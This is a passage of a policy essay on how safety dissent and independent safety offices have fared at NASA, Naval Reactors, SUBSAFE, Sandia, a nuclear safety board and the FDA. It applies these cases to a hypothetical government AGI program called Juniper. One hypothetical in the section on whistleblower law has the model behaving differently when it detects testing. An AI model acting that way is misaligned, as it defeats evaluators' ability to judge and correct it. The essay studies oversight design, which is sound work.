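In June 2024, NASA launched the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams in Boeing's Starliner capsule. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the space station, and it temporarily lost full control of its movement. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA then argued for months over whether Starliner could safely bring the astronauts home, which tested how well the agency had learned to handle dissent. It returned the capsule empty in September, and the astronauts came back on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

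The caution was justified. Another thruster failed during the empty capsule's descent, leaving only one working thruster to control movement in one direction. If that one had failed too, a crew on board would have died.

In February 2026 NASA released a 312-page report on the Starliner flight, and investigators interviewed 66 people for its section on the organization. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, some staff felt that, 38 years after Challenger, NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. Interviewees remembered yelling in meetings, and one said that opposing the optimists was like "pushing a rock uphill". According to the report, quoted in SpaceQ (2026), staff saw the leaders of Boeing and of NASA's commercial crew program as "dismissive of dissenting views". Scientific American's *NASA says a litany of failures* adds that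 people outside Boeing and the program felt particularly excluded.

Schedule pressure had also returned, in a different form. Planned launch dates kept slipping, and over about five years the program spent 41 months within half a year of one. For most of that time, staff were preparing for a launch that seemed close.

NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, was unusually blunt in telling employees that the failures of decision-making and leadership were more troubling than the hardware failures (*Message from Jared Isaacman*, Isaacman, 2026). He wrote that concern for Starliner's reputation had influenced NASA's choice not to declare a mishap, and that the crew program had at first investigated itself. NASA (2026) has now classified the flight as its most serious type of mishap. Isaacman was criticizing decisions made before he took over, which is easier than criticizing his own, but he also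 published the report with its unflattering quotations.

One cause was that NASA wanted two companies that could carry astronauts, so that it wouldn't depend on SpaceX. The report found that this sensible goal led the program to accept more risk from Boeing. This complicates the case for having several AI suppliers, because government officials who wanted to keep a second lab in business could be similarly tempted to accept a weak safety case from the lab that was behind.

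It is hard to say how much difference the dissenters made. NASA made the cautious choice about the crew's return, and the objections may have contributed. But its formal dissent process was well over a decade old by then, and many people still felt that managers didn't want to hear from them.

### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA's Administrator himself heard the dissent over Artemis II, the first crewed flight around the Moon since the Apollo program. On an uncrewed test in 2022, chunks had broken off the heat shield that protects the Orion capsule during reentry. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) reported that engineers were considering a new design or a different path through the atmosphere. The Artemis II shield was already on the capsule, so NASA kept it and changed the path.

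Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield researcher, spent months asking NASA's leaders to reconsider (Wattles, 2026, *NASA is about to send people to the moon in a spacecraft*). On January 8, 2026, Isaacman held a three-hour meeting to hear from him and other skeptics. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had helped review the damage and arrived with serious doubts. He left satisfied, partly because the engineers' computer model agreed with laboratory tests and reproduced the conditions that had caused the earlier cracks. Camarda still objected. He argued that the model could indicate when cracks would start but not how they would grow, and that their growth was the real danger. Olivas acknowledged this limitation but thought the crew would be safe anyway.

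Ed Pope, a heat shield engineer, put the chance of failure between one in five and one in fifty in Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*. The crew launched on April 1 and landed safely on April 10. The landing alone is weak evidence against Pope, because the crew had an 80 percent chance of surviving even at his highest estimate. The condition of the shield is better evidence that NASA's engineers were right. NASA (2026) found in its first inspections that the shield had lost much less material than the one on the earlier flight, which was consistent with ground tests.

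Camarda got a hearing with a top official, which Boisjoly never did, and he lost the argument. A working dissent process should sometimes end this way, since dissenters can be wrong. But Isaacman held the meeting less than a month before the earliest launch date and about a year after NASA had settled on its plan. By then, replacing the shield would have meant a long delay. If Juniper's engineers found a flaw in the plan for its training, they would need to reach the board before the run began, while the plan was still fairly easy to change.

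### Recording an objection and resolving it

POGO reviewed dissent channels at six federal agencies in 2020 and found two basic designs. Some channels only make sure leaders hear an objection, while others require the agency to investigate it and reach a conclusion.

The State Department's Dissent Channel is mainly a way to report objections. It dates from 1971, when the secretary of state had not been getting accurate information about the Vietnam War, a problem such a channel can help with. In 2013, for example, the diplomat David Holmes used it to criticize the department's confusing division of responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan. His message reached the secretary of state and led officials to reassess their approach. The Project On Government Oversight found few such successes, and Elizabeth Shackelford, a former diplomat, compared the channel to a shredder.

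The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Differing Professional Opinions process in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island reactor accident. An employee who can't settle a disagreement informally can submit it in writing, or ask a colleague to submit it if they want to stay anonymous. The agency then appoints a small panel of people who weren't involved in the original decision, and the employee can suggest a member. The panel examines the evidence and reports to a senior manager, who must issue a written decision. The employee can appeal that decision to the agency's top leadership.

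Hastings-Woodhouse recommends this kind of process for an AGI project, including the surrogate. The process suits technical objections, because a panel can rerun a test of Juniper or check whether a safety case left out an important result. A panel would have more trouble resolving an objection to Juniper's military use, since the experts might agree on every fact and still disagree about the use. Anonymity would also be hard to preserve in a secret program. If only five people had seen a result, their manager could probably guess who had objected.

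The available data don't show how well these channels work. POGO found that most agencies' channels get little use. Some employees told POGO they feared retaliation or considered the process a waste of time. Several said managers had punished them for using it, though others who had used a channel reported no retaliation. Some former senior officials thought low use might mean employees felt free to object informally. Many agencies don't publish even basic figures, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

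Staff surveys may be more informative than counts of complaints. In 2013 only a third of Federal Reserve employees thought it was safe to speak up and challenge things, according to a survey that POGO cites. A study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that year found that leaders' commitment was arguably the most important condition for an effective dissent channel. POGO notes that this is somewhat paradoxical, because leaders who welcome dissent have less need of a formal channel.

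An AGI program should therefore design its channel for a director who doesn't welcome dissent. The director shouldn't choose the panel or decide whether an objection deserves one. The safety board should receive a copy of each objection when the engineer files it, and the panel's deadline should fall before the disputed decision.

Contractors also need access to the dissent channel, which some agencies don't give them. Boisjoly worked for a contractor, Thiokol. Juniper's engineers would also work for a contractor, so a channel open only to federal employees would exclude nearly all of them.

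### What the law protects

Suppose an engineer at the laboratory reports that Juniper behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, and is fired a month later. Whether the firing was illegal would depend on who employed the engineer, whom they told and how a court viewed the danger.

The Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress passed in 1989 and strengthened in 2012, covers most federal employees. It protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Disagreeing with a policy isn't enough to qualify. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles retaliation complaints, told POGO it was "untested" whether the law protects someone for using a dissent channel. The Act doesn't cover the CIA, the National Security Agency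 and other intelligence agencies, whose employees have separate and generally weaker protections. The president could therefore reduce the staff's legal rights by placing the program in an intelligence agency.

Contractors' employees rely mainly on provisions in the defense authorization act for 2013, which use the same danger test. These protect reports to Congress, inspectors general and certain managers, among others, but not to journalists. They also do not cover work for intelligence agencies.

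Courts applying the danger test have considered how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. Boisjoly's warning would probably have met the test, because he identified a part that might fail the next morning and kill the crew. An engineer who saw a 1 in 200 chance of losing control of Juniper within the next two years would be describing a far greater harm, but the employer could argue that it was neither likely nor specific. Many of the most serious AI risks seem unlikely and unspecific until shortly before they happen.

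Hastings-Woodhouse suggests broadening the test to cover anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would protect more people who turned out to be wrong. That seems acceptable when an engineer reports to the safety board or an inspector general, who can check the claim in private. It would be much harder to accept for disclosures to the press, since a well-meant but mistaken disclosure could show a foreign government how Juniper works.

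An employee who gives classified information to someone not authorized to receive it usually loses the protection of these laws and may be committing a crime. A researcher who leaves an AI company today can publish a warning, perhaps at the risk of a lawsuit over confidentiality, but could go to prison for publishing the same warning after leaving a classified program.

Officials can also end a dissenter's career without firing them by withdrawing their security clearance, as Oppenheimer's case showed. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. Congress has since prohibited agencies from using clearances to punish whistleblowers, and employees can appeal within the executive branch, eventually to a panel of inspectors general. But that panel can only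 make recommendations to the head of the agency, and the employee can't do classified work in the meantime. For an AGI researcher, a year without access might be as damaging as dismissal, because the research would have advanced without them.

Staff of private AI companies may have no federal protection if they report a danger that breaks no law. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect them when they report security flaws or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and would let them seek reinstatement and double back pay. It would also prevent companies from using employment contracts to waive these rights. Grassley wrote the bill for companies, so employees of a federal laboratory would probably still depend on the older laws. The bill also keeps the requirement that a danger be substantial and specific,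 which is hard to meet when the risk is uncertain.

Senior civil servants now have weaker job protection. In January 2025 President Trump revived a plan, originally called Schedule F, to move career officials with influence over policy into a category without the usual right to appeal a dismissal. The administration estimated that about 50,000 positions would qualify. An engineer who tested Juniper might keep ordinary protections, but the official who supervised the testing and passed the results upward might not. In the Challenger and Columbia cases, managers at that level stopped the warnings, so making it riskier for such officials to deliver bad news makes the problem worse.

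### Employees acting together

NASA and Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) employees who signed letters of dissent together got publicity but little protection, even though a group is harder to ignore or punish than one person. In July 2025 more than 280 current and former NASA employees sent the agency's interim head a letter of formal dissent against "rapid and wasteful changes" that they attributed to the White House, as Flying reported. The administration dismissed their complaints. That same month, the EPA put about 140 employees on leave after they signed a similar letter.

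AI company employees have had more success. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and the company decided not to renew it. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought back Sam Altman, and he returned within days. The threat worked because another employer was ready to hire them all at once. But the employees were overruling a board whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of profit, and many expected to sell valuable shares, so this was not a case of employees pushing for caution.

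Employees organized on a larger scale in 2026. In February, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting the limits that Anthropic, their competitor, had placed on military use of its models. "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement by AI company employees, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signers were trying to address each company's fear of slowing down alone, which no internal dissent channel could fix.

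A state-led program would make this kind of action harder, though how much would depend on who employed the staff. Federal employees may not strike. When air traffic controllers did so in 1981, President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. Employees of a contractor generally can strike. In 2015 about 1,100 workers at the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles and dismantles American nuclear warheads, stopped work for more than a month in a dispute over benefits. Engineers at a contractor-operated laboratory would therefore have more collective power than engineers at a federal agency. But labor law mainly protects action over pay and working conditions, so it might not protect a walkout over Juniper's alignment.

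Secrecy would weaken them under either arrangement. Engineers in separate compartments might not know they shared a worry, and officials could stop them from circulating a letter that revealed anything about Juniper, as they did with Szilard's petition at Oak Ridge. A single national program would also leave no rival employer like the one that made the threat at OpenAI credible.

The government would still find a few hundred specialists hard to replace. When it fired striking air traffic controllers in 1981, supervisors and military controllers kept planes flying, but a program that had absorbed most of the country's leading AI researchers would have few substitutes. If half of the team that understood Juniper's training refused to continue, the director might have to negotiate even if the refusal was illegal.

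It would be better to give the staff a lawful way to object together before a dispute got that far. Congress could require the program to let employees circulate petitions on its secure network, where everyone with the right clearance could read them. If a tenth of the technical staff signed one, it could go to the safety board and the congressional committees that oversee the program without passing through the director's office.

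## Whether a safety office inside the state can say no

If a petition from Juniper's engineers reached the safety board, the board would still need the power to say no to the program, and its refusal would have to survive pressure from people who had promised the model by a certain month. Several American agencies have had an office with that kind of power over a program that presidents and generals cared about. At other agencies, an office had a duty to object but no power to stop the program. These agencies dealt with reactors, submarines, spacecraft, warheads and vaccines, so this evidence is again by analogy.

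### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors is the office responsible for the nuclear reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers. Admiral Hyman Rickover built it in the late 1940s and ran it for more than thirty years. As Rickover retired, President Reagan issued an executive order, effective February 1, 1982, to preserve the way the office worked.

According to the text at the Reagan Library (1982), the director must have a technical background in naval reactors and serves for eight years. The Secretary of Energy and the Secretary of the Navy can end the term early, but only if both agree. This protects the director less well against a president than against a single department, because a president could replace either secretary with someone more willing to end the term.

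The director of Naval Reactors holds posts in both the Navy and the Energy Department. The director reports to the Chief of Naval Operations and, through a senior official, to the Secretary of Energy, but can also go directly to the Secretary of the Navy or the Secretary of Energy. An admiral who wanted ships sooner could not simply order the director to skip a test, because the director's authority also comes from the Energy Department, which has no ships.

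The order gives the director control over reactor design, construction, testing, operating practices, training and safety standards, and a say in choosing the people who run the reactors. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board admired this arrangement, in which the engineers responsible for the technical requirements are also responsible for safety, instead of leaving it to separate overseers. Naval Reactors builds only the power plant, and other officers decide when the ship sails and what it does, so the arrangement may conflict less than it seems to with Hastings-Woodhouse's advice to keep the people who estimate risk apart from the people who build.

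This division would be hard to copy for AGI because a reactor is one part of a submarine, whereas Juniper's training is most of the program. An office that controlled the training would probably also be responsible for meeting the deadline.

By 2003 the nuclear Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That is an excellent record, but it doesn't show that the risk is tiny. If the true rate were one accident in 5,500 reactor-years, the Navy would still have had about a 37 percent chance of no accidents. The record makes rates above roughly one in 1,800 reactor-years unlikely, but it doesn't prove the rate is as low as the one in 10,000 that civilian regulators ask for, and a new AGI program would start with no record.

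Congress gave Rickover his independence long before any executive order did. In the early 1950s the Navy twice passed him over for promotion to admiral, which would have ended his career. A Senate committee then held up other officers' promotions until the Navy reconsidered. Later, presidents repeatedly kept him on past the normal retirement age. His successors have had to rely more on written rules, and the clean record in the two decades after he left suggests his practices survived him. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §2406*, the executive order now stays in force until a new law changes it, so a president cannot repeal it alone.

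An official who is hard to remove can also escape scrutiny. In 1985 the Navy Secretary censured Rickover for accepting gifts worth more than $67,000 from General Dynamics, which built submarines for his program.

Some of Naval Reactors' habits would be easier to copy than its legal position. Its leaders teach that if nobody offers a minority opinion, managers must critically examine the issue themselves. By contrast, NASA's managers took silence as agreement on the call before the Challenger launch. Naval Reactors also keeps a written history of the reason for every technical requirement, so that a later manager can't drop one merely because nobody remembers what it was for.

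### Three signatures for a submarine

On April 10, 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people on board. Nobody knows the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors tested 145 of them, on the condition that testing not delay the ship. Fourteen percent of those tested were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 joints on board were bad. One or more probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then shorted out electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. Ice probably blocked the system that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks.

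Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program that certifies only that a submarine can keep water out and can recover if some gets in. Other offices handle fire, weapons and reactors.

Three people have to agree before a submarine goes to sea for trials. The first is the program manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule and presents the evidence that the submarine is safe. The second is a technical authority, who sets the requirements and is the only one who can approve exceptions. The third is the head of a safety office that audits the work. Any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. A senior official then hears any dissent and makes the final decision. The submarine goes through a second review before it may operate without restrictions.

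The evidence consists of records that workers sign as they do each job, such as weld forms and test results. If a record is missing, the Navy cannot certify the work, however good it was. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the burden of proof placed the same way for AGI. The designers and senior managers routinely join the sea trials, which gives them a strong personal reason to want the records to be accurate.

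Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat. In the forty years after SUBSAFE began, it lost one. USS Scorpion, which was not SUBSAFE-certified, sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. Sullivan testified that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss, though investigators never settled the cause.

The long-run comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because submarines were already getting safer. Between the end of the Second World War and the loss of Thresher, the Navy lost only two submarines, Cochino in 1949 and Stickleback in 1958. At that lower rate, it would still have been expected to lose four or five more in the next forty years, with about a 6 percent chance of losing no more than one. SUBSAFE probably helped, but better designs and training may have helped too.

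The Navy's program also decayed. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that staff had grown complacent after years of success and had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. As part of the repair, in September 1985, 22 years into the program, the Navy added the independent safety office whose head is one of the three people who must agree. An AGI board that started well could decline in the same way, and its members might notice only after something had gone wrong.

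### NASA borrows the Navy's model

NASA had promised an independent safety office once before. After the Challenger accident, investigators asked for one with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office at its headquarters but didn't give it that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still relied on funding from the programs they were checking. By the time Columbia was lost in 2003, the shuttle program was tracking 4,222 hazards in its most serious category, where a single failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, about three quarters. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in the previous ten years.

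The Columbia investigators therefore recommended an independent technical authority modeled partly on Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE. It would control the standards and any waivers, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly, taking that decision away from the managers who had played down the foam losses. It would also independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters, rather than the shuttle program, would fund the authority.

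The investigators also used the Aerospace Corporation as a model. This nonprofit checks Air Force rockets and sends a formal letter when it judges one ready for launch. They credited it with reducing engineering errors and reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for the launches it checked, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The rockets were different, so the checking may explain only part of the gap.

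Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the investigation, wanted a system that would still work after public attention faded. He told Congress that he didn't think "we want to rely upon the intervention of management" once cost and schedule pressures returned, SpaceNews reported.

NASA put another admiral, Walter Cantrell, in charge of the new authority in August 2004. Under him, named experts held "warrants" for particular systems, such as propulsion, or for whole fields of engineering. Warrant holders could refuse exceptions to a standard, and their funding came from headquarters instead of a program's budget. If a warrant holder and a program manager disagreed about human safety, they could take the dispute to headquarters. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reported that even the least influential employee could now reach Rex Geveden, NASA's chief engineer, in no more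 than two complaints. But it also reported that Geveden's biggest challenge was making the system fully effective.

That summer, seven members of the group overseeing NASA's return to flight published a dissent in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). They warned that judging NASA's response one recommendation at a time could leave a misleading impression of accomplishment. The seven included William Wegner, who had been Rickover's deputy, and the astronaut Susan Helms.

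In early 2006 a new Administrator, Michael Griffin, ended the system of individual warrants and moved the authority into NASA's existing engineering departments. He kept the main idea, that a program manager could not change the safety requirements. Engineers would certify that the requirements were adequate, the manager would certify that the program had met them, and safety staff would check the manager's claim. All three would report separately to the Administrator. This was simpler to run and kept authority with engineers who knew the hardware. But many of those engineers also worked on the projects, so they were less independent than the investigators had intended.

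NASA later extended the arrangement to all its space flight programs and gave safety and medical officials their own technical authority. But in February 2026 the agency's outside safety panel, by then under Helms, listed technical authority among NASA's biggest challenges. The panel wanted it to be independent of cost and schedule pressure, consistent across programs, well funded, and supported by leaders over the long term, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026).

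Two of the panel's findings matter especially for AGI. The first is that contracts can weaken a safety office without changing its formal powers. NASA had bought crew transport as a fixed-price service while the vehicles were still in development, and the panel found that this confused roles and made it harder for NASA to see the engineering. If the government bought Juniper's work as a service, its safety office might have no right to see the training records. The second finding concerns staff. A safety office can keep its veto but lose the people who would know when to use it. NASA expects to have about 15,000 employees at the end of 2026, the fewest since 1960, according to SpaceQ.

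### Sixteen years to take old weapons off alert

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, had plenty of expertise but no veto. In 1968, after several bombers carrying nuclear weapons had crashed, a military committee set a new standard requiring that a weapon in a fire or crash have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion.

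By 1972 Sandia's engineers had worked out how to meet the requirement. A "strong link" would keep electricity away from the detonators unless it received a distinctive signal. A "weak link" would fail early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the strong link could melt. The engineers also recommended explosives that would not go off in a crash.

Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, reviewed the weapons already in service. He claimed only that nobody could presume they were safe any longer, not that they were unsafe. He convinced Glenn Fowler, a vice president, but a briefing for the laboratory's other leaders in February 1974 went badly. Some argued that fixing the old weapons would hurt Sandia's reputation by implying that it had been wrong for years. They also didn't want to spend research money on bombs that the military already had.

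Fowler wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission anyway, urging officials to fix or retire the older bombs. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* reproduces his letter. According to *Case study*, a 2022 history on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sandia's engineers then briefed more than 5,000 people between 1975 and 1990. The engineers used a scorched circuit board to show how heat could turn insulation into a conductor and send electricity around a safety switch.

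New bombs had the safer electrical design by 1976. The old ones stayed on alert through two serious accidents in 1980, when a loaded B-52 caught fire in North Dakota and a missile exploded in its silo in Arkansas. In 1989 Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn, who raised the matter with the Energy Secretary. In 1990 the *Washington Post* published articles about the danger, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took one of the missiles that most worried Peurifoy off alert. The forum history attributes the delay to stonewalling, evasion, and bureaucratic and military interests.

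The engineers could influence the next design fairly quickly because it needed their work, but they could not withdraw a weapon the military already relied on. If someone found a flaw in Juniper after it had taken over part of the country's cyber defenses, the safety office would be in Peurifoy's position unless it had the power to recall models as well as approve them.

Outsiders had little chance to help. William Stevens, the first head of Sandia's nuclear safety department, finished a history of the effort in 2001, in which he wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". The government released the history only 21 years later, after a freedom of information request, according to the National Security Archive (2022). In a tribute to Peurifoy, Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019) asked whether officials would respond any better to a major new safety problem today.

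### The laboratory directors' letters

Since then, the heads of the weapons laboratories have gained a direct route to the president. A 2002 law requires the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia to assess their laboratories' nuclear weapons every year. They must state whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing to be sure. Each director must also appoint a "red team" of experts to challenge the laboratory's conclusions. The commander of the nuclear forces writes a separate assessment.

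The directors send these assessments to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense, who may add comments but must pass the assessments to the president unchanged. The secretaries cannot withhold a warning the way General Groves withheld Szilard's petition. The president then forwards the assessments and comments to Congress. The law doesn't let a director stop anything, and most of the contents are secret.

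Contractors run the laboratories, so the directors are not federal employees. A partnership of two university systems and a research nonprofit manages Los Alamos, for example, and a subsidiary of Honeywell manages Sandia. An Energy Secretary therefore can't simply fire a director like a political appointee. Only certain officials may normally direct laboratory staff, but the U.S. Code bars officials from using that restriction to keep technical findings from reaching the Energy Department, the president or Congress.

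But the department grades each contractor every year, bases part of its fee on the grade, and decides whether to extend its contract. The contractor also normally needs the department's approval for its choice of director. A director who annoyed the department could cost the company a great deal of money, and the company could replace the director for it.

A laboratory's own interests can lead it to understate or overstate a weapon's flaws in its letter. Admitting a flaw may embarrass the people who designed the weapon, as Sandia's leaders feared in 1974, but it may also bring in money for repairs. Late in life, Peurifoy complained that the managers of the weapons program seemed to think their role was to increase its budget and protect jobs.

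Congress could require a similar letter from the director of Juniper's laboratory. A yearly letter would be too slow for a model that might have a successor within months, so the director should write one before each board vote. The law would also have to bar the government from cutting the contractor's fee because of the letter's contents. Even then, the director could warn the president about a danger, but no one would have to act on the warning.

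### A board that officials must answer but need not obey

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, from which Hastings-Woodhouse took her rules for appointing an AGI board, is an example of a safety body that relies on persuasion. It oversees about 100 facilities at ten Energy Department sites, including the plants that build and dismantle warheads. When it finds a serious problem, it sends the Energy Secretary a formal recommendation and publishes it. According to the Exchange Monitor, the Secretary must respond publicly but doesn't have to accept the recommendation.

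Public embarrassment can be effective. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* quotes an advocacy group, the Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, which credits the board with saving millions of dollars by preventing accidents and by persuading the department to change or drop unsafe building plans. That claim is uncertain because the group supports the board and prevented accidents are hard to count.

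The board can embarrass the department only about things it can see. In May 2018 the department issued an order that sharply limited the board's access to contractors, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*. Officials told the board they intended to preserve its access, but the board was not convinced. Congress sided with the board and wrote a right to prompt and unfettered access into the defense authorization act for 2020.

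The same act also stopped most board members from serving past the end of their terms, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The board needs three of its five members for a quorum and fell to two in early 2025. A member may stay on to preserve a quorum, but the board had already lost its quorum when acting chairman Thomas Summers's term ended that October, and he left. Only Patricia Lee remained, with a term that runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025).

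GAO had warned that with one member the board would lose the power to issue recommendations or hold hearings. Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to the staff, including the power to demand reports from the department, and the inspections continued. In April 2026, *FY26 Shutdown Impact and Lessons Learned* (Lee, 2026) advised the department to keep enough federal safety staff at work during any future government shutdown. The advice is sensible, but the department has no duty to respond to it, as it would to a formal recommendation.

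A president can therefore keep a board from acting by leaving its seats empty, and laws that restrict the removal of commissioners don't prevent this. An AGI board would need a rule for vacancies, for example that members stay until the Senate confirms their successors. Requiring the board's approval for the program to continue would be safer still, because an empty board would then stop the work and the president would have a reason to fill it. Empty seats don't hold up the program if the body can only advise or if companies may decline its reviews, as they can with CAISI's.

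### Two months of follow-up

In May 2020 the Trump administration started Operation Warp Speed, which paid companies to develop Covid-19 vaccines and to manufacture them before anyone knew whether they worked. The government needed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorize each vaccine before the public could receive it. Peter Marks, the FDA's head of vaccine regulation, had helped conceive the program but soon withdrew from it so that he would not be judging his own project.

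That September the FDA drafted a standard for emergency authorization. Companies would have to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months or more after the last dose, because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. This would make authorization before the November 3 election practically impossible. President Trump said the White House might not approve the standard, and the White House held the draft for about two weeks.

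On October 6, the FDA included the standard in papers it published for a meeting of its outside advisers. The White House cleared the formal version later that day. Trump called the standard a "political hit job".

The delay was short. Pfizer announced on November 9 that its vaccine worked, applied on November 20 after reaching the two-month mark, and received authorization on December 11. People were dying of Covid-19 in large numbers, so even an eleven-day delay did harm. But the FDA could tell a suspicious public that it had not lowered its standards for an election.

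The agency's legal position was weaker than this outcome suggests. The president could have fired the FDA commissioner, Stephen Hahn, at any time. Congress had given the power of emergency authorization to the health secretary, who had delegated it to the FDA and could have taken it back. The companies gave the agency a good deal of protection, because nine vaccine makers had publicly promised on September 8 not to apply until they met the FDA's requirements. Overruling the agency might not have produced an application, and a vaccine authorized over its objections would have done little good if people refused to take it.

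Earlier that year the FDA had been much less firm. In March, on thin evidence, it authorized emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted for Covid-19, and it revoked the authorization in June. No large trial was under way that the agency could insist on finishing, and many patients and doctors wanted the drug immediately.

A president who wanted to use Juniper inside the government would not need the public's trust in the same way, because ten thousand copies could start writing code without any member of the public agreeing to use them. A safety office that relied on public confidence would therefore have the most influence before an outside release and much less over internal deployment.

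### What the refusals had in common

| Body | Term of office | Reporting line | Legal power to stop work | Own technical staff | Public visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | Eight years | Navy and Energy Department | Yes, over reactors | Yes, including two laboratories | Low |
| SUBSAFE's technical and safety offices | None fixed | Navy command, separate from program managers | Yes, by withholding certification | Yes | Low |
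| NASA's technical authorities | None fixed | Up to the Administrator, outside the program | Partial: they can refuse waivers, but the Administrator can overrule them | Yes, though many also support projects | Medium, through an outside panel's yearly reports |
| Sandia's safety engineers, 1974–1990 | None fixed | Laboratory managers | No | Yes | Very low until 1990 |
| Weapons laboratory directors | None fixed | Contractor and Energy Department, with letters to the president | No | Yes | Low, since most of the letters' contents are secret |
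| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Five years | Outside the Energy Department | No | Yes, but small | High |
| FDA during Operation Warp Speed | None fixed for the commissioner | Health secretary | Yes, over public use of a vaccine | Yes | High |

The bodies whose refusals held could stop the work simply by withholding something the program needed, such as a reactor, a certificate or an authorization. Sandia's engineers and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had to persuade someone else to act, and the work continued unless that person did.

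A long term of office doesn't distinguish the strong bodies from the weak ones, since both Naval Reactors and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board have one. Publicity helped the FDA but was not enough for the nuclear board, and Naval Reactors has managed with very little publicity. Every body had technical staff, so the table can't show what would happen without them, though the experience of the shuttle program suggests that safety staff who depend on a program's money tend to stop raising concerns.

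The bodies that held firm also had allies the program could not ignore. Senators protected Rickover, and the vaccine makers' promise protected the FDA. SUBSAFE needed less protection because nobody in the Navy wants a submarine to sink. Its three offices argue about whether a submarine is safe enough, but they agree on what would count as failure and who would suffer from it. An AGI program might lack that agreement, because the president might honestly believe that waiting was more dangerous than going ahead.

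All these bodies knew roughly what they were trying to prevent. A submarine inspector can test a pipe joint with ultrasound, and a vaccine regulator knows how soon most side effects appear. SUBSAFE certification depends on whether each part meets its requirement, not on an estimate of the probability of an accident. Juniper's board could not work that way, because nobody has a complete list of the ways an AGI might fail. Even a board with every power in the table could approve a dangerous model because no one had thought of the right test.

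The sample is also small and far from random. The Columbia investigators chose Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation because they had done well. They didn't look for failures among organizations with the same structure, and they warned that no organization can run a dangerous technology forever without an accident. SUBSAFE also took some methods from Naval Reactors, and NASA took its technical authority from both, so the seven rows represent fewer than seven independent cases.

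## Who decided when Washington and the AI companies clashed in 2026

Two disputes in 2026 are more direct evidence of how officials would treat a safety objection in an AGI program than the histories of reactors, submarines and vaccines, because officials were trying to control AI models. The Department of War fought Anthropic over what the military could do with Claude, and the government later restricted the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The state had only partial control in both cases, since private companies trained the models and kept deciding how to use them internally. The disputes still show which officials took charge and how much technical evidence they wanted before acting.

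### "Any lawful use"

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and at first the relationship went well. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

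In the fall of 2025 the department wanted Claude for a new platform called GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

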